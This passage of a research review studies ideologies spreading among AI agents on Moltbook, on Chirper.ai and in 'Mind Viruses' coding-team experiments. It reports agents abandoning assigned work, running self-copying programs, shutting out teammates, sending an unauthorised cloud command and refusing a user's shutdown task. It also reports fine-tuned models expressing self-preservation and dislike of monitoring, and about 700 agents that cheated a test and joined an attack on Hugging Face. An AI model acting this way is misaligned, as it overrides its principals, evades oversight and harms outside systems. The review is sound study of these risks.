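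Votes were also a poor measure of support. The highest-scoring post in their data had about 730,000 upvotes, but the data included fewer than 30,000 agents. Another post described a flaw in the voting system and included a program that sent 50 votes at once. Three of the four top posts, which called on agents to awaken or break free, came from accounts named SlimeZone, EnronEnjoyer and MilkMan. The same three names appear in a separate investigation by Ning Li, among four accounts that wrote about a third of the comments Li first collected, almost all on one day. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Li concludes that one person ran all four accounts, though the variety of their comments could also point to several people.

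### Telling people from agents by their timing

In *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), Li tried to find out how much of the activity came from people prompting their agents. OpenClaw agents can check the site on a schedule, usually every four hours or more. An agent left to itself should therefore post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who tells an agent to post can do so at any time. Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the intervals between an agent's posts divided by their average:

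$$\mathrm{CoV} = \frac{\sigma}{\mu}$$

Li classed agents with a value below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced. By this standard, 15.3 percent were autonomous, 54.8 percent were human-influenced, and the rest fell in between. These percentages cover only the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times, out of nearly 56,000 in the data.

The method assumes that an autonomous agent posts nearly every time it checks the site, but agents also decide at each check whether they have anything to post. If an agent posts with a fixed probability *p* at each check, the coefficient of variation of the time between its posts is √(1 − *p*), so it counts as autonomous only if it posts at more than three quarters of its checks. The table applies Li's limits to some invented agents.

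| Agent | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts at every check, four hours apart | 0 | Autonomous |
| Posts at a random half of its checks | 0.71 | In between |
| Posts at a random tenth of its checks | 0.95 | In between |
| Posts after 1, 1, 1, 1 and 16 hours because its owner prompts it | 1.5 | Human-influenced |
| Posts every four hours, except for one gap of 68 hours | 1.85 (for ten intervals) | Human-influenced |

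The last row is realistic because a security breach took Moltbook offline from 31 January to 3 February. Li says the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but the stated start and end times are about 68 hours apart. Unless the calculation excludes the shutdown, it can make a perfectly regular agent look human-influenced. An agent on a laptop that its owner closes at night would also look less regular than it is.

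Timing can also hide human involvement, since a person can prompt an agent on a regular schedule. More importantly, timing can show when a person intervened but not where an agent's views came from. An agent may run without supervision and still preach a religion because its owner wrote that religion into its identity file.

Li relies mainly on the shutdown to validate the method. Afterwards, every agent's owner had to set up a new access key for it. Li reports that 87.7 percent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall, and concludes that human-operated agents returned first. But Li writes elsewhere in the paper that scheduled agents resumed posting before human operators did. In either case, the order of return partly reflects how closely owners were watching the site. Two other possible signs of human involvement,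 promotional wording and the characteristics of owners' accounts, were unrelated to timing.

The 54.8 percent is therefore a poor estimate of how many agents were voicing their owners' ideas. The study is better evidence that irregular, human-driven activity was common, which fits the daily rhythm that Zhang and colleagues found. The two studies also conflict less than their titles suggest, because Zhang and colleagues measured what agents posted about, while Li tried to measure who had prompted them. Talk of religion could have appeared within days because people encouraged it.

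### Who founded the Church of Molt?

Crustafarianism appeared on 29 January with a post announcing that the Church of Molt was open and that "63 Prophet seats remain". The next day, the X user rk wrote that "my ai agent built a religion while i slept", in a post that ForkLog reproduces. According to rk, the agent wrote the theology, built a website and had gained 43 prophets by morning.

*Prophet bots* (Hyde, 2026) describes the creed, which an agent called RenBot presented as "a religion for agents who refuse to die by truncation". Truncation is the loss of text that no longer fits in a model's context. Under the creed, an agent should shed stale information as a lobster sheds its shell, and keep what is true. The creed has five tenets, three rituals and 32 verses, many of which read like advice on managing files.

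Li argues that a person was probably behind it. The first post came from an account that posted at irregular intervals, and the post's absurd humour seemed to Li more typical of a human author. Li traced six themes that had made headlines, including the religion and the manifestos against humans, and found that none began with a clearly autonomous agent.

This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Li could classify only four of the six originators by their timing, and since only 15.3 percent of classified agents counted as autonomous, four agents picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li also treats the fall in the religion's share of posts after the shutdown, from 0.51 to 0.18 percent, as a sign that it had depended on human effort. But use of the phrase "my human" fell even more steeply, from 17.2 to 4.4 percent, and Li attributes that phrase to the site's own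 instructions, which suggested that agents share something they had helped their human with that day. A steep fall therefore doesn't show that people had been prompting agents to post about a theme.

rk's account is no more conclusive, because it is an unconfirmed boast. Even if it is true, it does not show what the agent's identity file contained or how rk had described the task. However, agents can produce such material with little help. When Alexander asked an agent to take part in Moltbook, its comments resembled everyone else's. Alexander expects owners' prompts ranged from "post about whatever you want" to text for the agent to post word for word.

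Shared models and circumstances explain much of the creed's content, whoever wrote it. Many of the agents ran on Claude, and conversations between copies of Claude tend to turn spiritual even when nobody suggests it. All the agents regularly lost their context. The lobsters came from the software, which had a lobster theme and had briefly been called Moltbot. An agent with this information could have compared memory loss to moulting without reading about the Church of Molt. *Let There Be Claws* (2026) sorted early posts by topic and found several groups of religious posts, with keywords such as "holy completion" and "eternal prompt". It does not determine whether the agents had similar prompts, had influenced one another, or both.

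A better way to trace influence is to follow details that agents are unlikely to invent independently, such as the church's web address or the command that installs its files. Papadopoulos and colleagues did this in a search for mind viruses among Moltbook posts up to 18 March. Removing a large spam campaign left about 700,000 posts. They used keywords and then a language model to find about 2,000 posts, by only about 400 authors, that tried to get other agents to spread something. Then they looked for other posts with the same links or phrases, or with similar content.

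In nearly every case, one or a few accounts had written most of the related posts. In the most prominent example, seven accounts posting in near-perfect synchrony drove a campaign inviting other agents to post in a submolt called m/askmoltys and to include the whole invitation in all their future posts. Some agents did so, but nearly all of them stopped when the seven accounts did. The agents that joined apparently didn't recruit any others.

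Crustafarianism did slightly better. One agent wrote most of the posts, but others contributed more than in the other campaigns, and some kept posting for a while after the main author slowed down. The church offered an installation command that overwrote an agent's identity file and memory with its scripture, much like the script that had some success on the researchers' imitation of Moltbook, but other agents wrote fewer than ten of the posts containing the command. The religion was also famous among people by then, so some owners may have signed up their agents after reading about it.

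The installation command also makes the number of followers hard to interpret. The church claimed 1,061 adherents on its website, according to Hyde. An agent that runs the command has the creed in its files, but it may never have considered whether the creed is convincing. If its owner ran the command, the agent had no part in the decision.

The search by Papadopoulos and colleagues could have missed quieter forms of spread. It started from posts that openly asked to be passed on, but an agent might retell a creed in its own words without any such request. It also covered only public posts, so it couldn't detect agents that had stored a creed and never posted about it. Among the posts that did openly ask to be passed on, however, clearly none spread very successfully from agent to agent on Moltbook.

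Researchers could test where the creed came from by running many groups of agents on empty copies of the site, with the default identity file and no instructions about religion. If lobster religions kept appearing, shared models and circumstances would be enough to explain the original. If they appeared only when an agent's owner had asked for one, the case for a human origin would be much stronger.

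### A year on Chirper.ai

The data on Moltbook's religion cover only a few weeks, which is too short to see whether agents gradually influence those around them. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (Hashemi and Macy, 2026) covers a longer period. It analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an older network resembling X, from April 2023 to May 2024. Most agents started with a backstory, a short description of a character. The agents also had a memory of their past posts and actions, and they chose for themselves whether to post, reply, like something or follow another agent.

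The agents showed homophily. Posts by agents in the same community were 1.22 times as similar as posts by agents in different communities. Mutual influence alone could produce this difference, so Hashemi and Macy also examined agents when one began to follow another. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow an agent who was already similar to them as to follow a random one.

After that, the similarity between connected agents' posts rose about sixfold in a year, while the posts moved away from the agents' backstories. The same rise occurred among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so similar backstories can't be the whole explanation. This is the best observational evidence that agents on a social network influence one another over long periods.

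But Hashemi and Macy call their study descriptive, not causal, and there are other possible explanations. The agents could see lists of trending posts, so two connected agents with similar interests might have responded to the same news. The whole population may also have been converging. The agents' posts became easier for an AI-text detector to recognise over time, as one would expect if they were all settling into a common style. A change in the site's underlying model could have the same effect. Comparing the connected pairs with pairs that started out equally similar but never connected would show how much the connection itself contributed.

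Some of the most popular subjects on Chirper.ai had little to do with the agents' backstories. Agents posted about AI rights and the theory that the world is a simulation. Some of their hashtags called for killing all humans, and others for saving humanity. When Hashemi and Macy scored agents' attitudes to humans from −1 to 1, the agents formed two clusters near the extremes. The weak link to the backstories suggests that the agents' owners had not simply assigned these views. However, conflict between humans and machines is a common theme in science fiction, so agents with the same training could have arrived at both positions without persuading one another.

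Hashemi and Macy also tested how well a model could predict an agent's views. On a scale where 100 is perfect, it scored 80 for attitudes to humans when given only the agent's backstory, and 83 when also given the posts and opinions of the agent's neighbours. For political leaning, the score rose from 64 to 69. These improvements may not be due to influence, because they would also appear if agents chose neighbours who already shared their views.

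## Does taking up an ideology change how agents speak of autonomy and service?

An agent may tell a user who wants help something different from what it posts for its peers. An ideology could change what the agent says about autonomy (who should decide what it does) or service (what it owes the people it works for). The most direct evidence comes from the chain of short meetings, in which Papadopoulos and colleagues asked carriers everyday questions and scored the answers from 0 to 2.

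### Asking without naming the ideology

Each carrier had a turn to look through its files before answering a question, usually one of three for its ideology. The AI-welfare carrier that wouldn't help a user shut down old agents refused on principle. It said it probably knew enough about migration and preserving data, but was "not the right mind" to advise on this. It had just read that an earlier agent, Whirl, had chosen to treat the carrier as real before it woke up.

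A user who disagreed with a friend's claim that China is superior asked a carrier of Chinese supremacy for arguments against it. The carrier instead called China's superiority a "structural inevitability" and began to explain why the user had failed to find any counterarguments. It was willing to answer, but it used the request to promote its own view. An ideology can thus make an agent serve users less well without making it refuse, and counting only refusals would miss this effect.

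The paper prints both answers as examples of a score of 2, so they show what a strong effect looks like, not how common it is. In some of the experiments, an agent counted as having adopted the ideology if its scores averaged at least 1 across the questions. An agent that scores 1, 1 and 1 has the same average as one that scores 2, 0 and 1, but the first touches on the ideology in every answer, while the second expresses it fully in one and ignores it in another. The first pattern may be better evidence of a disposition, since a disposition is a tendency across situations.

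The scores also need a baseline, because models differ before exposure to any ideology. According to Scientific American, most chatbots say they are not conscious, but Claude 4 said it was "genuinely uncertain". If an agent running on Claude expresses uncertainty about its moral status after taking up an ideology, it may have changed very little, whereas the same answer from a model that normally denies having any inner life would be a larger change.

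Papadopoulos and colleagues wanted to question the agents in the coding teams too, but some models reacted so strongly to the sudden switch from work to questions that the answers were unusable. The team agents' views therefore have to be inferred from their messages and memory files. In these, a GPT-5.4 agent noted a right to "protection against arbitrary memory erasure", and a Gemini agent proposed a right for agents to examine their own internal activity without a third party's involvement.

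However, the seed agent's instructions for AI welfare included asking other agents which concrete right they were owed that nobody had named yet. The scoring guidelines for the memory files reserved the top score for agents that went beyond argument, for example by proposing specific protections. An agent that politely answered the question and took notes could therefore look like a convert. The GPT-5.4 note lists its right as a "suggested" one, which could reflect a belief or just record the discussion. To find out how much the question contributed, researchers could put it to agents that have never heard of AI welfare.

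### From supremacy back to service

The AI-supremacy texts changed in the opposite direction. In the teams, the seed agent's instructions called human assignments "containment" and told it to ignore them. That text failed in the chain of short meetings. The version that spread there left humans a "sacred authority to define ends" and claimed only that AI was superior at achieving them.

The two versions have the same label, but an agent following the team version should refuse a task from a user, while one following the chain version should accept it, though it might insist on doing the task its own way. Another AI-supremacy text from the chain even cited the user's interests as a reason to spread the ideology, warning that otherwise "the user's goals decay". So the ideology already included concessions to service before the agents began to retell it.

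This change went further as agents retold the ideology. Lace, the late carrier that was idling until humans gave it something to do, still used the ideology's vocabulary, but its message no longer included any claim that AI was superior at anything.

One explanation is that trained helpfulness acts as an attractor in Sperber's sense. Developers train models to assist people, so a model that retells an ideology may reconstruct it as something a good assistant could believe. The ideology would then gradually lose its claims that agents should rule but keep its claims that they should be competent and ready. If that is right, training protects against such ideologies even when an agent fails to refuse them outright.

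But the same drift could occur without such a tendency in the model. OpenClaw's default identity file contains advice on being helpful, and every new agent started with a fresh copy of it, whereas the ideology came only from the previous carrier. If each agent took 80 percent of its new outlook from the previous carrier and 20 percent from the default file, only about 11 percent of the original ideology would remain after ten hops. The wake-up message also told each agent that the user had set it up and that it should continue its task or find one. Lace may have been waiting for a human's instructions because its own instructions repeatedly mentioned a human.

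It's also possible that agents drop any contentious claim, whether or not it conflicts with service. The chain that began with American supremacy ended with a document about processors, and an AI-welfare chain lost its position on AI rights. Neither change made the agents noticeably more useful to anyone. When copies of Claude talk freely, they tend to end up discussing consciousness rather than offering help. If helpfulness is an attractor, it may be one mainly for agents that believe they have a user.

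Researchers could separate these explanations by replacing the default identity file with one that values independence and removing the user from the wake-up message. If late carriers still waited for humans to set their goals, training would be the likelier cause. Researchers could also start some chains from a creed of total obedience. If the moderate position is a true attractor, those chains should become less servile and move towards the same position as the supremacist chains.

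### How Moltbook's agents wrote about their humans

Crustafarianism, the best-known creed on Moltbook, took a moderate position on service from the start. *Moltbook* (Cooperman, 2026) lists its five tenets as "Memory is sacred", "The shell is mutable", "Serve without subservience", "The heartbeat is prayer" and "Context is consciousness". Only the third is clearly about an agent's relationship to people. It could mean that an agent should help willingly but keep its own judgement, or that nobody has a right to command it. An ordinary assistant that helps with most requests and refuses harmful ones could already agree with the first reading, so an agent that professes this tenet may not have changed its views.

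Other posts show a similar mixture. Cooperman quotes an agent that sympathised with complaints about summarising PDFs but advised patience, because "the boring stuff funds the interesting stuff (for now)". *Autoreflection* (2026) quotes one early post that described Moltbook as a space for agents that were not "being useful", and another that read, "My human gives me AUTONOMY." In the second post, the agent has autonomy because its owner granted it. An agent in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) went further, saying it had become "chii" by its own choice, not because its human had named it.

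These examples suggest that researchers should measure attitudes to autonomy separately from attitudes to humans. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* classifies 30.87 percent of posts under a theme that covers sentience, autonomy and existential status. Zhang and colleagues found words such as "consciousness" or "autonomy" in 29.2 percent of posts, but they also found that posts in favour of humans outnumbered posts against them by 21 to 1.

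That ratio comes from counting posts that matched certain keywords. Of 137,485 posts, 13,644 (9.92 percent) matched the pro-human category and 646 (0.47 percent) the anti-human one. The ratio doesn't show what share of agents liked humans, because about nine in ten posts matched neither category and one prolific account could write hundreds of posts of either kind.

Keywords may also detect one attitude better than the other. Friendly posts tend to use a few stock phrases, while hostility can be expressed through sarcasm or a long argument about obsolescence. Suppose the search found 80 percent of the friendly posts but only 20 percent of the hostile ones. There would then be about 17,055 friendly posts and 3,230 hostile ones, a ratio of roughly 5 to 1. But Zhang and colleagues note that anti-human posts were often satirical, so some of the 646 counted as hostile probably were not. The margin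 is large enough that friendly posts probably did outnumber hostile ones, but the exact ratio is unreliable.

Agents' responses to hostile or manipulative posts are also hard to interpret. Zhang and colleagues classed 17 percent of these responses as philosophical engagement, 7.5 percent as warnings or other defensive replies, and 4.9 percent as compliance. They see the willingness to philosophise as a weakness. But an agent can discuss a manifesto without endorsing it, and some of the philosophical responses may have been objections.

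Zhang and colleagues' figures don't quite support their further claim that the agents who talk most about identity interact least. When they sorted agents into four equal groups by how much they used such language, the heaviest users had interacted with 22.1 other agents on average, compared with 35.4 in the next group down and only 18 among the lightest users. If agents picked up talk of autonomy mainly from one another, one would expect the heaviest users to have the most contacts, but they had fewer than the group below them.

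None of this shows that adopting an ideology changed any agent's attitude, because nobody measured the same agents before and after. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that owners' configuration files specify what Moltbook agents believe and how they communicate, though some owners leave more latitude than others. *MoltNet* (2026) followed 148,000 agents for a month and found that they posted more after a popular post, and that their next posts moved away from their stated personas. If posts about breaking free attract votes, agents may write more of them without having adopted an ideology.

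### Training a model to say that it is conscious

Developers can also train a claim into a model's weights and see which other attitudes come with it. In *The consciousness cluster* (Chua et al., 2026), as summarised in *When AI Says It Feels* (Ishikawa, Ikeda and Ohba, 2026), existing models were fine-tuned, or trained a little further, on text containing claims to be conscious. The models then expressed preferences that the text had not explicitly mentioned. They expressed a desire for autonomy and persistent memory, dislike of having their reasoning monitored, and sadness about being shut down, and they said that they deserved moral consideration. They still stayed "cooperative and helpful" on practical tasks.

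This is the strongest evidence that one belief can change what a model says about autonomy, because the researchers chose the belief and the other attitudes followed. A plausible reason is that these ideas appear together in the text models learn from. Fictional characters who discover that they are conscious machines usually come to fear being switched off and to want freedom, so a model that has learned to say it is conscious may also express that fear and that desire.

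If reading a claim in context works the same way as fine-tuning on it, ideologies could be more robust than the retelling experiments suggest. An agent told only that agents are conscious might come up with the demand for persistent memory on its own, even if every earlier carrier had left it out. But the late AI-welfare carriers give reason to doubt this, because they spoke of treating one another as minds but no longer took a position on rights. Fine-tuning also repeats a claim many times and changes the weights, so it may have much broader effects than reading the claim once.

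The effect was largest in GPT-4.1 and smaller in Qwen3-30B and DeepSeek-V3.1. These models differ in their developers, training data and earlier instruction on how to talk about themselves, so comparing only three can't show which difference matters. Some developers may train models more firmly to deny having feelings, and those denials may be harder to change.

Ishikawa and colleagues ran a related experiment on five much smaller models. They wrote 100 questions on topics such as fear of death, self-preservation and independence, and used 90 of them for training. Each model answered each training question several times, and an unaltered copy of the model scored how human-like the answers were. The training favoured the higher-scoring answers. For comparison, they trained a second version of each model to favour the least human-like answers.

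The training worked, even on questions the models had not practised. When asked whether it felt anxious that its existence would end, the human-like version of Qwen3-4B answered yes, while its counterpart answered that as an AI it had no self that could be anxious. But the human-like models still answered that they were AI when asked whether they were human.

The training directly rewarded a wish to go on existing, so this experiment can't confirm that such a wish follows from a claim of consciousness. It is more useful for checking whether a model that talks like an independent being also becomes worse at serving users. The table shows how the human-like version of each model differed from its opposite, in percentage points.

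| Model | Truthfulness score | Correct answers, mostly after hearing a user's opinion | Answers changed after "Are you sure?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | −1.89 | +0.78 | −0.38 |
| Qwen3-4B | −0.54 | +0.21 | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.56 | +0.45 | +0.25 |
| Gemma 2 2B | −1.40 | +0.28 | +1.58 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.87 | +1.57 | +2.92 |

The differences are small, which fits the report that models claiming consciousness remained cooperative. Talking about independence also didn't make the models consistently keep to their answers. The human-like Llama more often gave the right answer after a user offered an opinion, but it was also more likely to change its answer when challenged. The Qwen models hardly differed from their counterparts in that respect. Each model was compared with one trained in the opposite direction, so part of any difference may come from that opposite training.

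### Playing a part or changing one's mind

A sceptic could say that all these agents are playing a part, and that the one that declined to help with the shutdown was writing what a member of the covenant would write, just as the agent with a pirate's identity file wrote like a pirate. Alternatively, the agent that declined may have done so because its dispositions had changed.

The two readings overlap more than they seem to. An agent that plays the same part in every conversation while a file is loaded, and declines the same requests however they are worded, has a disposition in the sense used here, whether or not we call it acting. The open questions are how far the change extends beyond the topics in the file, how long it lasts, and how easily an instruction can remove it.

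The set-up of the chain of short meetings favours role-play, because the standing instructions told every agent to "embody" the persona and tone of its identity file. An agent with a creed in that file was following this instruction when it talked like a believer. This doesn't explain every case, because agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5 often kept the ideology in separate files, which the instruction didn't cover.

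Researchers could test the effect of that instruction by presenting the same creed to different agents as a persona to embody, as notes from an earlier session, or as a character in a user's novel. If only the first group answered everyday questions as believers would, the instruction would explain the effect. If the agents that read about a fictional character scored as high as the first group, the questions would not be measuring belief.

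Another test is to ask a carrier to set its files aside and answer as it otherwise would. If it still declined to help retire the old agents, that would suggest it had changed beyond the role it was given. If it helped, the result would be less informative, because an agent whose views had changed could also imitate an ordinary assistant on request.

Role-play is a weaker explanation for models that acquired the belief through training, since no instruction tells them to play anyone. Training may have changed which character the model plays by default, but if that character appears under all sorts of instructions, calling it a role makes no difference to what we would predict. Researchers need to test whether it does appear that widely, because in experiments by Nief and colleagues, a trained preference for wolves almost vanished when one line of the standing instructions changed. Varying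 the instructions given to models trained to claim consciousness would show whether their wish for autonomy is equally fragile.

It would also help to know whether a model's statements match its internal activity. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience* (2026) asked several open models many questions about their own sentience, then used "truth-classifiers", programs that estimate from a model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. The models denied being sentient, and the classifiers gave no sign that these denials were lies. But Tangermann reports in *If You Turn Down an AI’s Ability to Lie* that when researchers reduced a model's ability to lie, it became far more likely to claim self-awareness, which suggests that the usual denial may be insincere.

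These results support different conclusions, and both depend on correctly identifying the internal signs of truth or lying. Neither concerns agents that have taken up an ideology, but researchers could use truth-classifiers to compare an agent before and after it takes one up. An agent that was only acting might say it objected to monitoring while the classifier marked the statement as false. Researchers would also need to check that the classifier still worked on plain facts, since fine-tuning could disturb the internal activity it relies on.

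An agent that keeps its new attitude in unrelated tasks may only be staying in character, so this carryover is weaker evidence of a changed disposition than it seems. AE Studio found that when a model was led into describing its own experience, the effect carried over to tasks that didn't call for introspection, but AE Studio allows that this could be sophisticated simulation.

Tests that use trade-offs are harder to pass by adopting a general style of speaking. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) uses trade-offs designed for AI to test whether models' preferences are coherent, and *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) combines what models say they prefer with tests of what they choose. To study ideologies, researchers could ask an agent how much accuracy on a user's task it would give up to keep its memory. If it would accept a loss of 10 percent but not 20, it should also accept 5 and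 refuse 50, however they word the question. An agent that accepted 50 and refused 5 would be expressing a wish to keep its memory without a stable view of how much accuracy that was worth.

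## Does taking up an ideology change what agents do?

A few days after the first religions appeared on Moltbook, Scott Alexander asked in *Moltbook: After The First Weekend* (2026) whether followers of a religion founded by agents would stop making tool calls on the Sabbath if it forbade them. To obey, they would have to stop in their ordinary work as well as on Moltbook, which would hold up their owners' projects one day a week.

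Alexander asks the broader question of whether agents' posts have real causes and real effects, leaving aside whether the agents mean what they post. If an agent complains that it hates building a cryptocurrency site, its owner can look for causes by checking whether it is building one and whether it complains more when the project has more bugs. To look for effects, the owner can tell the agent to make money, let it choose between another cryptocurrency site and an online shop, and see whether it picks the shop. Alexander compares agents that act on their posts to someone at a Renaissance fair who plays a barbarian warlord so faithfully that they rob the bank and overthrow the mayor, at which point it hardly matters whether they are still playing.

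Moltbook's first days produced little evidence of real effects. One agent proposed a one-day strike against the companies that supply agents' models, and two agents offered to take part. Alexander would have counted even a small strike as a real effect, but an offer to join is only a statement. An agent's own report that it has changed its behavior is also weak evidence. One agent thanked a peer for a way of working that, it said, had stopped it from spending weeks debating software design. Alexander almost believed this, then noticed that agents of this kind had existed for only a few weeks.

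Even a proper test of whether believing agents keep the Sabbath would need a comparison group of agents without the creed, because many owners don't work on Saturdays. Suppose believers make 50 tool calls on an ordinary day and 10 on a Saturday, while the other agents drop from 50 to 20. The creed would then account for only 10 calls of the believers' 40-call drop.

### Do agents act on the views they state?

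Mooney, Woldense and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Agents Behaviorally Coherent?*, tested whether agents' stated views predict how they behave in conversation. They gave each agent a demographic profile and asked it to rate a statement, such as "taxes help to meet the needs of society", from 1 to 5. They also asked it nine yes-or-no questions about how easily others change its mind. Then they paired agents to discuss the statement, and a language model scored their final agreement from 1 to 5. The nine topics ranged from immigration to whether Coca-Cola is better than Pepsi.

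If agents act on their stated views, like-minded pairs should agree and opposed pairs should disagree. Like-minded pairs did often reach the highest level of agreement, but opposed pairs typically ended up neutral and rarely disagreed outright. This pattern appeared in several model families and sizes, and it persisted when the researchers tried to counteract sycophancy by telling agents which side to take. Pairs that shared a dislike also agreed less than pairs that shared a liking, even though they had just as much in common.

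An agent that says it rejects an ideology may therefore put up little resistance when a colleague promotes it, and one that has adopted it may drop the subject as soon as someone objects. But these results cover only what agents say in conversation, and two polite people who disagree about taxes may also end a chat on neutral ground. The results are better evidence that agents avoid open conflict than that their stated views don't affect what they do.

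Smolin and Wilder found more consistency when capable models made one-off decisions about matters of fact, with nobody to please. Perhaps an agent's views guide its choices better when it decides alone than when others are present. Researchers could test this by giving the same agent the same decision in both settings. The overwork study measured what agents wrote about their jobs, not whether they then worked differently, so it can't settle the question.

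### What converted teams did

The coding teams in *Mind Viruses* offer more direct evidence, because Papadopoulos and colleagues could see which commands the agents ran and which files they wrote. In the whale-welfare run, agents kept programming but for a different purpose. They wrote code for translating whale sounds, and one suggested turning the team's software toolkit into a hub for whale research. They also planned to contact whale researchers, though they had no email access.

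Gemini 3 Flash teams that took up AI supremacy went further. In one run, the seed agent told its teammates that liberating machines was the real work. One teammate acknowledged this and asked what the first stage was. Agents then dropped their coding tasks, wrote manifestos, and created programs to spread the text to other files and keep it in place.

The most serious act, in one of 20 runs, was a command that an agent sent to the cloud service hosting its workspace. It did no real damage, and the self-copying programs and similar acts were much more common. But 20 runs are too few to estimate the rate of serious acts precisely, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 25 percent. At the observed rate of 5 percent, a company with 100 converted teams should expect about five such acts.

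Agents also turned against teammates who had not adopted the ideology. In an AI-supremacy run, one agent called another a "Hostile Artifact" and urged others to lock it out of the code. In a Chinese-supremacy run, an agent complained about a silent teammate and announced that the network was "83% pure", meaning five agents out of six. Such talk was fairly common with both kinds of harmful ideology, both between the seed agent and its recruits and among agents that had all started with ordinary instructions. The researchers counted how often agents talked like this, but not how often they shut a teammate out.

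The agents may have done these things because they were asked to, rather than because they believed in the ideology. The seed agents assigned tasks as well as preaching, and coding agents are used to taking requests from teammates. An agent that builds a map of whale sounds because a colleague asked it to may care no more about whales than before. To separate the effects of requests and belief, researchers could have one seed agent request the map without mentioning whale welfare, and another argue for whale welfare without requesting anything. If only the second led agents to start their own whale projects, the ideology would be the more likely cause.

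The adoption score can't show whether agents' behavior changed either, because it depends only on each agent's memory file at the end of the session. An agent that finished all its coding tasks and then wrote a passionate note about whales would get the top score, while one that spent the whole session on whale software but recorded only the file names could score much lower. In the AI-welfare runs, DeepSeek agents didn't write the idea into their memory files, so they might have acted on it without affecting their scores.

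Some agents also claimed in their memory files to have acted on their ideology. One Gemini agent listed altering the team's statistics program to carry its creed among its achievements. Another, converted to German supremacy, wrote that it had purged and realigned several files and two fellow agents. These claims need to be checked by inspecting the files, since the agents wrote in a grandiose science-fiction style throughout.

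The score also can't show what the agents would have done next, because the team experiments ended just before the program was due to wipe their context. An agent whose notes praise whales might still do an unrelated task normally. Restarting the same agents with their memory files and such a task would show whether the ideology still affected their work.

The action texts give more direct evidence of whether agents follow the instructions they store, because the researchers checked for both. Some agents adopted an instruction but kept some judgement about how, or whether, to carry it out. Agents that took up the text with the installation script often didn't follow it exactly, because they inspected the script before running it. Another agent agreed to receive the cryptocurrency text but warned that it would refuse anything deceptive.

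### Norms on an unauthorised message board

In July 2026, about 1,200 agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks used an unauthorised message board to look for ways to cheat the test, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation. Nobody had introduced an ideology to the group, so the incident can show which norms agents develop and pass on while working.

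*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) draws on more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The three researchers, from METR and Redwood Research, which study risks from AI, had only six days at OpenAI and relied on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the material. Sol was also one of the two models in the incident, though about 95 percent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model. The researchers warn that Sol's summaries may exaggerate how well the agents coordinated.

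When the attack started, 533 agents had already spent at least four hours on the board, and over 90 percent of them took part. This measures uptake better than 700 out of 1,200, because the 1,200 may include agents that had stopped running before the attack began. But agents usually found the board while already looking for ways to cheat, so the 533 were unusually willing to break rules, which is the selection problem Anderson raised. Some of those who took part may also have done so only briefly.

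The board's conventions make it possible to watch a norm spread. On the evening of 9 July, one agent created a mailbox for others to leave it messages and announced it to everyone, but nobody used it. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea, apparently independently, and noted in its reasoning that this was not the existing convention. Its mailbox attracted messages. About eight hours after that, a third agent set one up, and within minutes a fourth had inspected it and copied the pattern. This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found. The first two mailboxes were probably separate inventions, though a simple count would have made them look like the start of a trend.

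Agents began to sign messages cryptographically after one of them accidentally posted under another's name. By the end of 13 July, at least 19 agents had posted the keys needed to check their signatures, and agents had sent 429 signed messages. A later group of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the practice from the first group. However, one agent seemed to trust a message because it was signed, without checking the signature.

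Agents also used the words HOLD and VETO to keep one another from interfering with shared work, and some took these rules seriously. In one team, the agent that owned a shared file stopped responding after the file disappeared. A teammate had a backup but hesitated to break the rule that only the owner could write to the file. It looked for a precedent, found that another agent had waited before stepping in, and announced a countdown so that others could object. Nobody objected, so it restored the file, and the owner later thanked it. Another agent did little more than observe the form of the rules, giving its peers about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then taking their silence as consent.

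Such norms could lead an agent to treat a peer's message as permission. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an agent that hesitated to attack Hugging Face because its task didn't cover harming real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and went ahead, although its peer had no more right to authorise the attack than it did. It had apparently learned to respect a go-ahead without checking whether the sender had the authority to give one.

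### Risks taken for the group

Agents on the board often wrote about helping "peers" or the "collective". Wijk and colleagues found that the agents usually shared discoveries freely and rarely bargained over them. The researchers noticed no agents trying to benefit from others' work while pursuing only their own tasks. One agent reasoned that helping a peer wouldn't improve its own score but would be altruistic, and that it had plenty of budget left.

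Some agents went further and ran experiments that could end their own run, or ruin their chance of passing, to gather information for the others. This is weaker evidence of commitment than it seems, because many of them believed they could no longer pass anyway. An agent that puts its chance of passing at 2 percent gives up only a twenty-fifth as much by volunteering as one that puts it at 50 percent.

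Recruiters often looked for agents with little budget left, and they told reluctant volunteers that a ruined run had no value. One agent had a very large budget left and worried about wasting it. After others urged it to sacrifice itself, it decided that its prospects might be close to zero and called the sacrifice rational. Another agent promised to sacrifice itself in an experiment, then tried to put it off for two hours. A peer reminded it of the promise and said the information would save hundreds of others. The agent reasoned that "continuity and fairness" required it to go ahead, though the investigators could not confirm that it ran the experiment.

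The behaviour of the agent that first proposed one of these types of experiment is more revealing. It had promoted the practice, and others followed it at some risk. When its own run was nearly over, it prepared to take part too, but then weighed the benefit to the others against the risk to its own task and withdrew minutes before submitting its work.

The agents' stated reasons for joining the attack also suggest that solidarity was not the main motive. Wijk and colleagues had their analysis agents label the reasoning of the 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several reasons per agent. Of these, 97 cited wanting information about how the test would score them or access to the scoring system, 25 cited an assignment from another agent or a division of labour, and only 21 cited helping peers or the collective. The investigators did not have time to check the labels closely,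 but the gap is large.

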